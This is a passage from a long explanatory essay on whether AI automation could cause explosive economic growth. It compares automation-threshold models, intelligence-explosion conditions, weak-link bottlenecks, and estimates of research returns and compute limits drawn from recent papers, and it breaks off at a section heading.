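If AI does the same share f of tasks everywhere, the left side is f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.53), or 7.53f. It exceeds 1 when f is above 1 / 7.53, which is 13 percent. The other thresholds come from the same sum with some of the shares set to zero:

| Where AI does tasks | Calculation | Share needed |
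|---|---|---|
| All four sectors | 1 / 7.53 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 1 / 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 1 / 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 / 1 | about 100% |

Hardware research accounts for two thirds of the total in the first case. Automating a hardware research task counts five times as much as automating a production task. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives this ratio as about ten, but with the values above, ten is roughly the ratio of hardware research to general research (5 / 0.53).

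Full automation of software research puts the economy at the threshold, so a little automation elsewhere makes a large difference. If AI does all software research and 5 percent of tasks in the other three sectors, the left side is 1 + 0.05 × 6.53, or 1.33.

Automation also raises growth before it reaches the threshold. If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector and the human workforce keeps growing at its old rate, the equations above multiply long-run growth by (1 − f) / (1 − 7.53f). For an economy that would otherwise grow by 3 percent a year, this gives:

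| Share of tasks automated everywhere | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3% |
| 5% | 4.6% |
| 7% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 12% | 28% |
| Above 13.3% | rises without limit |

By this formula, growth doubles when AI does about 7 percent of tasks, while Davidson and colleagues put the figure at 8 percent. In both cases, the last few percentage points raise growth the most. Steady growth of 20 to 30 percent a year requires f to be in a narrow range, between about 11.5 and 12.1 percent. An economy that automates more than 13.3 percent of its tasks also reaches 20 to 30 percent growth, but only on the way to higher rates. The model is therefore much more likely to predict ordinary growth, or an acceleration that continues until something outside the model stops it, than growth that settles at 20 to 30 percent.

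### What the 13 percent leaves out

The most important limit is the assumption that σ equals 1, which means that abundant AI labor on a few tasks can make up for scarce human labor on all the others. Suppose AI does 13 percent of tasks and AI labor grows a millionfold. At σ = 1, the total labor input rises sixfold, and more AI labor would raise it further. At σ = 0.5, even unlimited AI labor could raise it to only 1.32 times what people supply on their own.

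The paper acknowledges that bottlenecks from human tasks are an important feature of the economics of AI, and it calls its result "a statement about possibility". It also finds that growth can still explode with σ below 1 if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Other limits it discusses are the physical difficulty of building enough computing capacity and the time growth can take to accelerate. Just above the threshold, output might take many decades to approach infinity.

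The 13 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of how close the economy is to explosive growth. GATE, for example, starts with 10 percent of tasks automated in 2025. It counts tasks differently, but if f were 10 percent everywhere, the table above would imply long-run growth of 11 percent a year, and growth so far shows no sign of that. The result is more useful for comparing sectors. It suggests that automating chip research would increase growth far more than automating the same share of office work.

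### Whether software is enough on its own

Designing and building better chips takes years, but AI companies can use better software almost immediately. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, therefore ask whether AI progress could accelerate through software alone. They define an intelligence explosion as AI making years of progress in months or less. The team includes researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft as well as academics.

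They start from the usual idea equation, with A now standing for the quality of AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (research input)^λ

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research input is proportional to A, because software that is twice as good supplies twice as many effective researchers. Replacing research input with A (times a constant) and dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ−β). As software improves, this growth rate rises if λ is greater than β (equivalently, r > 1), stays constant if r = 1, and falls if r < 1. The condition r > 1 is the explosion condition from the NBER paper with f_S equal to 1 and every other share equal to zero.

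In one calculation, Chan and colleagues use estimates in which λ exceeds β by 0.39. Progress then becomes 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast with each doubling of software quality, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

AI progress could speed up for a while even if r were below 1, because automation would start by greatly increasing the number of researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day (tokens are the pieces of text that language models produce). In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a person a day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while leading AI companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues consider anything from 2 million to 200 million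 plausible. The estimate assumes that AI as capable as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

It isn't clear how to measure software quality in this model. One improvement might let a company run twice as many copies of the same AI, while another might make each copy smarter. The model treats both as additional researchers, but a very large number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, regards a model based on efficiency alone as something of a lower bound, since AI could also use its research time to become more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models efficiency and capability separately, so its condition for an explosion has two parts instead of one.

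Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone can't cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way. Small experiments can already predict some results at larger scales, and better methods might extend this.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, questions whether r > 1 is enough for an explosion. In the standard equation, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. But no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. Trammell adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once. Better tools for dividing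 and coordinating the work can raise this limit. If it rises at least as fast as the number of effective researchers, r > 1 is still enough. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automated research may raise the growth rate but not keep raising it indefinitely. Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises, so estimates of r alone can't establish that an explosion would happen.

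### Whether the loop is already strong enough

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, generalize the software condition to any number of feedback loops. They add up all the effects of a 1 percent improvement in algorithms on the pace of further improvement. If the total is more than 1 percent, AI progress sustains its own acceleration, even with no growth in human labor or computing. In the equation above, the direct effect of existing software is 1 − β and the effect through additional AI researchers is λ. Their sum exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which is the software condition.

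This version doesn't require full automation, so researchers can compare it with current data. Cunningham and colleagues measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI tests. They estimate that a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They put the actual figure at around 9 percent since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the figure has been rising.

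Anthropic's own measurements also show rapid automation. According to Chan and colleagues, the company reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. If f_S were 0.26 for all software research, it would contribute 0.26 to the explosion condition in the NBER paper. Automating 15 percent of hardware research as well would bring the total to 1. But the 26 percent is one company's count of completed work, and the remaining 74 percent might well include the tasks that limit progress.

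### The odds that AI progress accelerates

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, give rough probabilities for three feedback loops. They wrote the note for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. The software loop is the one described above. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, and in the chip production loop, AI and robots build more of them. The probabilities assume that AI has fully automated the work in each loop and that people do nothing to slow it down:

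| Feedback loops operating | Their view of r | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | around 1, possibly slightly higher | about 50% |
| Chip technology alone | comfortably above 1 | about 65% |
| Chip production alone | well above 1 | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | sum of the two | about 75% |
| All three | sum of the three | about 90% |

The chip production loop is the strongest because it works even without new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives an r of 1, and any improvement in robot design raises r above 1. Scarce raw materials would lower r.

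As in the NBER paper, the strengths of the loops add up, so two loops can accelerate together when neither could alone. The note's combined probabilities may therefore look low. It gives 75 percent for software and chip technology together, but if the loops were independent, the chance that at least one of the two would be sufficient by itself would already be 82.5 percent. The combined figure is lower because, according to the note, the loops are likely to succeed or fail together. For instance, all three would be weaker if greater intelligence turned out to be of little help in research. The note is rough by its own description, and its figures are best read as judgments informed by the evidence on r.

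### From faster AI progress to faster economic growth

These probabilities are about AI progress, which could accelerate for some time without explosive growth in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding better training algorithms, from the broad ones that most other work requires. AI might quickly get better at AI research while remaining much less useful elsewhere.

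In the NBER paper's equations, growth depends heavily on the share of tasks AI does, even when σ equals 1. Suppose the amount of AI labor doubles every year, general technology stays the same and ordinary capital keeps up with output. If AI does 5 percent of workers' tasks in producing goods and services, the added AI labor raises output by 2^0.05 − 1, or 3.5 percent, a year. For the same doubling to produce 30 percent growth, AI would have to do about 38 percent of those tasks.

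## The case from weak links: the slowest tasks hold growth down

The 13 percent threshold assumes that plenty of AI work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of human work on others. Economists who expect moderate growth mostly reject that assumption. A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs nurses, and the number of nurses then determines how many patients it can treat. In an economy where every task is essential in this way (σ below 1), AI could take over most work and still leave growth close to its historical rate for decades. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement about growth between economists and AI researchers to these weak links.

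### Steady growth with almost everything automated

Aghion and colleagues showed that machines can take over nearly every task without growth speeding up. In the simplest version of their model, automation is the only kind of technical progress, and each year machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do. Suppose that fraction is 1 percent and σ is 0.5. If people start out doing everything, they do 37 percent of tasks after a century and 13 percent after two. In the long run, output grows by 2 percent a year. Half of that growth comes from concentrating the same workers on fewer tasks, and the other half comes from having fewer slow tasks left to hold up production.

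In their simulation, capital's share of income starts at zero and levels off at about a third, even as machines come to do almost everything. Machines produce so much that the price of their output falls, and people spend most of their money on the few things that still require human work. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described in 1967 how slow-improving sectors take up a growing share of the economy.

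Growth generally isn't steady if machines also get better at the tasks they already do. In another simulation, technology improves by 2 percent a year, automation is just fast enough to keep capital's share constant, and the growth rate keeps rising. If automation is fast enough relative to investment, capital's share goes to 100 percent and the economy ends up at Y = BK. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) has a model in which machines take over new tasks quickly enough to outweigh the falling price of what they produce, so capital eventually does everything even though the tasks are hard to substitute for one another. A low σ therefore doesn't guarantee moderate growth unless automation is also fairly slow.

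Aghion and colleagues apply the same reasoning to research. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining research tasks each year and σ is 0.5, effective research input grows by 2 percent a year even if the number of researchers stays constant. With returns to research of one third, that adds about 0.7 percentage points to the growth of technology. This would be very welcome if the population were shrinking, but it is far below explosive growth.

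If machines do every task in both production and research, the limit disappears, and Davidson's condition from the previous section implies that any positive r is enough for a singularity. But with σ below 1, an economy that automates 97 percent of its tasks and never automates the rest eventually grows only as fast as people improve at the remaining 3 percent.

Aghion and colleagues also describe two obstacles that could remain after full automation. One is that good ideas may run out. AI could improve on human researchers but, in their fishing analogy, it "would not change what is in the pond". The other is that physics limits how much some technologies can improve. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and the laws of thermodynamics prevent them from getting much better. If electricity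 is essential, power plants could limit growth however capable AI becomes. The power plant argument is stronger against a singularity than against 30 percent growth, because a fully automated economy could build more plants without making them more efficient.

### What automation contributed to past growth

Machines have been taking over work for two centuries, so it should be possible to estimate how much automation has contributed to growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, attempt this for the United States since 1950 and use the results to simulate the future.

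In their model, a firm does each task with a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper. A firm that replaces its payroll clerks with software does so once the two cost about the same, so it gains almost nothing on the day of the switch. It gains later, because software gets better every year and payroll clerks mostly don't. This leads to a simple equation:

TFP growth = baseline + (capital's share of income × machine advantage)

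The machine advantage is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs, in percentage points a year. The baseline is people's improvement plus every other source of TFP growth. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate a baseline of −0.1 and a machine advantage of 3.6. Capital's share averaged 0.35, so TFP growth was −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year.

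According to these figures, people have hardly improved at the tasks they do without machines. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible. They doubt that today's college graduates are much better than those of 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer. (The official TFP figures already exclude gains from longer education.)

To separate the baseline from the machine advantage, they needed to know how quickly machines took over tasks, which no statistical agency records. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that finds sources and writes reports on them. For each sector, it listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could do in principle, then estimated how far firms had automated each one at roughly ten-year intervals. In private business, the average level of automation rose from an estimated 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent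 in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

The 81 percent includes everything from tractors to spreadsheets, so it can't be compared with the 13 percent threshold, which counts only the tasks that AI takes over from today's workers.

Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth. The machines' output would have become so cheap that capital's share of income in 2023 would have been close to zero instead of 42 percent. Further improvements would have affected only a tiny part of the economy.

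Other sectors would have lost less. If automation had stopped in 1987, retail and software would have lost about half of their later TFP growth, car manufacturing 57 percent and the computer industry 20 percent. Farming would have lost 28 percent if automation had stopped in 1950. The calculation assumes that machines would have improved at the same pace without any new tasks to take over. Jones and Tonetti point out that researchers would presumably have worked on other things instead, so the 87 percent is a way of dividing up past growth rather than a prediction of what would have happened.

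The results for private business depend heavily on σ and on ChatGPT's estimates:

| Assumptions | Baseline, at most | Machine advantage, at least | TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3, automation as measured | −0.1 | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.1, automation as measured | 0.4 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.5, automation as measured | −0.9 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 1.1 | 0.1 | not calculated |

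A loss of 134 percent means productivity would have fallen since 1950. The last row is more worrying because the minimum machine advantage almost disappears if ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two. Stopping automation might then have reduced growth by as little as 0.04 percentage points a year, and nearly all of the 1.2 percent could have come from something other than automation.

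It is hard to say how likely such an error is, because Jones and Tonetti have not yet repeated the measurement enough times to estimate its margin of error. In their January 2026 draft, they called it the key "weak link" in their results. They put the machine advantage at 5 points or more in that draft and found that stopping automation would have eliminated essentially all TFP growth. By March, the figures had fallen to 3 points or more across the sectors and 87 percent of TFP growth for private business. The general pattern, in which growth comes from handing tasks to machines that improve quickly, is easier to believe than any particular number.

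### Two simulated futures

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a constant share of its output on research, and new ideas make machines much more productive and people slightly more productive. Since research uses the same goods as everything else, automation speeds it up too. The returns to research are one third, people improve at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year, and the economy reinvests 20 percent of its output. σ is 0.3. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, other calibrated models of AI and growth use higher values, between 0.5 and 0.67.

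In one scenario, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines keep the 3.6-point advantage they have had in private business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only about 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. For the next 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether machines eventually do every task or people keep the last 3 percent forever. After that, growth explodes if machines do every task and falls toward 0.5 percent if they don't.

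In the other scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their advantage was 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the historical rate. An economy that only started accelerating now would reach each stage several years later.

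In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) considers it "distinctly possible" that AI will speed up growth, but he expects weak links to delay the largest gains. His slides for a May talk include newer runs of both scenarios. In the faster one, which he calls "Moore's Law everywhere", growth in 2040 is now 13 percent instead of just under 10. The slower scenario has barely changed.

The slides also give everyday reasons to expect delays. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the American military research agency, held its 2005 race for them. In Jones's example, even unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent, because software makes up about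 2 percent of the economy.

Radiology and driving are fair examples of how slowly new technology can spread, but both come from a period when each AI system could do only one narrow task. They don't show how long it would take to automate a job with a system that could learn every task the job involves.

### Bottlenecks inside research

Research has its own weak links. A laboratory with a million AI scientists may still have to wait for cells to grow, patients to finish a trial or a factory to make a prototype. Benjamin Jones, one of Aghion's co-authors, studies this problem in "Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development" (2025). He measures the importance of automated work by its share of research costs, which is much easier to observe than its share of tasks. As Jones and Tonetti summarize the paper, bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when AI automates research.

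Suppose AI takes over the work that accounts for half of research costs and can do unlimited amounts of it, while the other half stays as it is. If σ is 0.5, total research input doubles and then stops rising. With returns to research of about a third, technology ends up 25 percent better than it would otherwise be. If σ is 0.3, research input rises by 35 percent and technology by about 10 percent, so in both cases the gain is worthwhile but far short of explosive growth.

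These results assume the low returns to research that economists estimate for the whole economy. Davidson and colleagues use an r of 5 for computer hardware, so doubling research input would eventually make hardware 32 times better. The gain would still happen only once, but it could cause several years of extremely fast progress in chips. Bottlenecks within research therefore matter much less in a field where extra research is very productive. The gain would also be larger if researchers moved to the remaining tasks after AI took over their work.

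### Small gains over ten years

Some economists are skeptical about AI's effect on growth without relying on a long-run simulation. In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimates the gain in TFP over ten years by multiplying four numbers: the share of the economy made up of tasks that AI could affect, the share of those tasks that firms will find it profitable to automate, the average cost saving, and labor's share of the value produced. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same formula with larger numbers. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two:

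| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy in tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of the value | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The results differ by a factor of ten, though no single input differs by more than a factor of three. Most of the gap comes from how much work AI takes over. Acemoglu's figures imply that firms will use it for less than 5 percent of the economy's tasks within ten years (0.20 × 0.23). Aghion and Bunel's imply 30 percent. The MIT Stone Center applies a similar formula to the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues and finds a TFP gain of 2.1 points a year even in the extreme scenario, where AI affects half of all tasks.

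A formula like this can't produce explosive growth, whatever numbers go into it. Even if AI could affect every task, firms found all of them profitable to automate, and the cost of the labor fell to zero, TFP would rise by 57 percent over ten years, or 4.6 percent a year, because labor's share is 57 percent. The formula is an approximation for small changes, and it leaves out extra investment and faster research, which produce the high growth rates in other models. Acemoglu's 0.07 points is an estimate of the savings from limited automation, not evidence about what would happen if AI could do nearly all work.

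### The case against double-digit growth soon

Moll and Imas take the possibility of explosive growth more seriously. They describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think its capabilities are already exploding. They also show that an undergraduate growth model, with automation added and harmless-looking parameter values, produces double-digit growth within a short time, and they conclude that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits.

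Their argument is that such a model leaves out much of what determines growth in practice. They list five assumptions, all of which they think must hold for growth to reach double digits in the next 10 to 15 years:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending a large part of their income on the things that machines produce, rather than on messy jobs, services they want from another person, or goods that need scarce materials.
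3. Someone buys all the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

The second assumption applies the weak-link argument to what people buy. If machines make clothes and films almost free, people may spend the savings on restaurants, childcare and houses in good locations. If they do, output will grow only as fast as the economy can supply those.

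The fifth assumption seems too strong. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, cheap AI workers can push growth above 30 percent a year without any improvement in technology. Explosive progress in research would make double-digit growth much easier, but it isn't necessary. The assumptions are also connected. Fast automation would probably bring more investment and more automated research, so all five are more likely to hold than multiplying their separate probabilities would suggest.

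Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about how much richer people will be instead of how fast the economy will grow. Growth of only 4.7 percent a year would make people twice as rich in 15 years. Growth of 16.6 percent would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. If growth takes a few years to speed up, it has to be even higher afterwards to reach the same level. By this standard, their baseline of 4 to 5 percent is already a huge change. The exercise is a useful check on careless forecasts. It mostly shows that a tenfold rise would be unlike anything people have experienced, though it can't show that one is impossible.

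Moll has also put money on this view. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he pays the philosopher William MacAskill $40,000 if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American output per person rises within a year to at least 15 percent above its previous peak. Otherwise MacAskill pays him $10,000. The comparison with the previous peak is meant to exclude a rebound from a recession. Two other people have bet $25,000 each on fast growth, against a total of $200,000 from Andrew Ho. At these four-to-one odds, both sides break even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 percent.

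The bet will test forecasts for the next few years, but it won't settle which growth model is right. Moll would win if growth were 10 percent a year, although that is about twice his own baseline. He would also win if growth exploded in 2036. He would win even in the faster simulation by Jones and Tonetti, where growth reaches only about 10 percent by 2040.

### Whether automation will stay slow

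The most direct reply to the weak-link models is that they assume much slower automation than progress in AI suggests. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Its author accepts much of Jones's reasoning and thinks the same model would produce this result if automation came earlier.

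The disagreement is mainly about robots. Jones and Tonetti mention several tasks that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten classroom and rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of those tasks economic growth requires. He estimates that the slower simulation implies human-level general labor no earlier than the 2040s. He also notes that the model's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many tasks.

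In Jones and Tonetti's equations, when capital keeps pace, automation adds to growth in proportion to the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At σ = 0.3, the historical rate of 1.7 percent adds about 2.4 percentage points. For automation alone to produce 30 percent growth, machines would have to take over about a sixth of the remaining tasks every year, roughly ten times the historical pace. People still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023, and at that pace they would do only about 5 percent after seven years.

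Some cognitive work may already be changing that quickly. Anthropic's jump from 1 to 26 percent in research and development work completed by AI covers more than a sixth of the remaining work in less than half a year. But that work is done on computers and is unusually easy for AI to take over. For Bayesian Investor's prediction to hold, AI would have to take over nursing and electrical repairs just as quickly within a few years. The post's evidence is rapid improvement on AI benchmarks, mostly for cognitive work, and robot software that learns dexterous movements. This is a reason to doubt that automating physical work will take until the 2040s, but it is fairly weak evidence for 2030.

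Bayesian Investor also argues, too strongly, that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. In a fully automated economy, capital can move to whatever is scarce, so a slow task doesn't stop growth, but it still lowers output per unit of capital, B. In the earlier example, B was 0.4, reinvestment was 20 percent and growth was 3 percent a year. If machines became infinitely productive at half of all tasks and stayed the same at the others, growth would rise to 27 percent when σ is 0.5 and to 17 percent when σ is 0.3.

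## How strong the returns to research are, and how much depends on them

The effect of the returns to research, r, depends on how much of the work machines do. If machines do all the work in both production and research, and no essential input stays scarce (σ is 1 or more), any positive r satisfies the explosion condition, and r affects only how fast growth accelerates. If machines do only part of the work, or only the research, whether growth explodes depends on r. For example, if software does all of its own research on a fixed stock of chips, growth explodes only if r is above 1.

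### Estimates for the whole economy and for chips

The best-known estimates come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020). They put r at 0.32 for the American economy. They measure research input as spending on intellectual property divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Between 1948 and 2014, this input grew by 5.15 percent a year, while TFP grew by 1.41 percent. The simplest way to estimate r is to divide TFP growth by the growth in research input, which gives 0.27.

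For computer chips, the estimate is about 5. At that r, chip performance can double every two years if research input grows by about 7 percent a year. With an r of 0.32, research input would have to nearly triple every year for TFP to improve at the same pace.

The evidence behind the 0.32 figure is weaker than its wide use suggests. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used the same American data to test whether research raises TFP at all. They could not rule out that it has no effect, and the TFP series would look much the same if technology had improved by itself. Research and TFP both rose so smoothly that the 66 years of data carry about as much information on the separate values of λ and β as three independent observations would. If one assumes that research does raise TFP, the data give an r of about 0.25, but other evidence has to support that assumption.

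The main difficulty is deciding what counts as research input. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of artificial light, which has fallen enormously, but gave up because they did not know whose research to count: the fall came from better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Someone studying chess programs could count the people who work on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. The narrow count usually grows faster in a young field because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in input means a lower r for the same progress. Spending is also an imperfect measure of input, because doubling it may partly just raise researchers' wages, and the extra researchers may be less productive than the existing ones.

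TFP is also hard to measure. One set of estimates puts China's TFP growth after 1978 at 3.6 percent a year, while another puts it close to zero.

The figure for chips is at least as doubtful. Erdil and colleagues cite critics who found that Bloom and colleagues' results change under other reasonable measures of research input, especially for chips. The 13 percent threshold depends heavily on the chip figure, because hardware research accounts for two thirds of the total behind it.

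### Estimates for software

Software is easier to study because a program's efficiency is easier to measure than a country's. Erdil and colleagues got their best data from Stockfish, a chess program. Its developers run many automated tests of proposed changes, so the number of tests per day is a reasonable measure of research input. To measure output, the researchers estimated how much less computing each new version needed to play as well as the previous one.

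Between 2013 and 2024, the efficiency of the chess engine Stockfish grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, while fitting the full idea equation to the data gives 0.83. The division is reliable only when research and progress are both growing at steady rates, which they often aren't in a young project.

They had much less data for four other kinds of software:

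| Software | Research input | r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | Authors of papers | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Authors of papers | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | Authors of papers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

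Each of the last four estimates combines a single figure for the field's average speed of improvement with deliberately vague starting assumptions. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1.

The most cited figures in the AI debate come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. They also counted paper authors, so the estimates cover published research rather than research inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues give the 90 percent ranges as 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so r could easily be below 1 in two of the three subfields. Ho and Whitfill consider the data in this debate less reliable than most people realize.

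Even if we knew r precisely, it would not determine how quickly progress accelerates. The calculation that has AI progress becoming ten times faster within about a year and a half uses the averages from these three subfields, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is odd, because duplicated work should keep λ below 1. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed the same, β would be 0.36, and the tenfold speed-up would take nearly four years.

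### Estimates for AI companies

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r for the leading AI companies by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Algorithmic efficiency triples each year, meaning that training a model to a given level takes a third as much computing as the year before. The companies' staff and their computing for experiments also roughly triple each year, so r is about 1.

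Other estimates of algorithmic progress give very different answers. The table keeps the assumption that research input triples each year and changes only the measure of progress:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What it measures | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Initial training, all sizes | 1.0 |
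| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All stages, a 2026 estimate | 2.1 |

This range is wide enough to reverse one of the paper's conclusions. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, a 15 percent gain in research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, assumes that r is 1. If r is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the current gain of around 9 percent would already be past it. But the 9 percent is probably too high, because it is based on Anthropic engineers' reports that AI made them four times as productive, described in the paper as very likely an overestimate.

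The companies could settle much of this by publishing data. Outsiders don't know how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research, and there are no public figures for spending on those AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest an experiment in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

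### Computing as a limit on research

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves. Experiments already use most research computing. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to the final training of models it released. Researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, by another estimate.

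These shares matter because automation adds researchers without adding chips. If a company divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of spending shows how much 1 percent more of that input adds to total research input. With labor at one third of spending, 1 percent more researchers would raise research input by a third of a percent. An r of 1 for all inputs together would then be an r of one third for researchers alone, so an acceleration from software alone would need an overall r above 3.

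That calculation holds the computing for experiments fixed, which is too pessimistic if better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs. A company could then run more experiments on the same chips, so the number of experiments would grow along with the number of AI researchers, and the full r would apply. But this works only if small experiments remain informative. If a useful experiment has to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest training run, better algorithms don't allow more experiments, because they make the training runs and the experiments more effective in the same proportion.

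Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing. They fitted two versions of a CES function, the kind of equation economists use for tasks, to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their data provide the limited evidence, mentioned earlier, against an explosion from software alone if experiments have to keep pace with the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, and the sample of four companies over 11 years is small.

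How much a shortage of computing would matter is very sensitive to σ, which here measures how readily researchers make up for missing experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, works through a case with σ at about 0.83. Unlimited AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold, and no more. The earlier CES function, with equal weights on researchers and computing, gives that limit and several others:

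| σ between researchers and computing | Most that unlimited researchers can multiply research input |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | about 30 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

A 30-fold limit would rule out a singularity from software alone. But if ideas did not get harder to find, the first year could still bring as much progress as a few decades at today's pace. A twofold limit would hardly be noticeable next to the growth in computing power that companies buy anyway.

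Forethought quotes Epoch AI as saying that there is no good estimate of this σ, and that values from other parts of the economy should inform the guess. Those values are a poor guide to the extreme case because they come from moderate changes in the ratio of one input to another, while automation could multiply the number of researchers by a thousand or more without adding chips. That many researchers might design smaller experiments or find improvements by reasoning alone, or they might all have to wait for the same machines.

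### AI researchers compared with human ones

All these estimates come from human research, and there are reasons to expect both higher and lower returns from AI.

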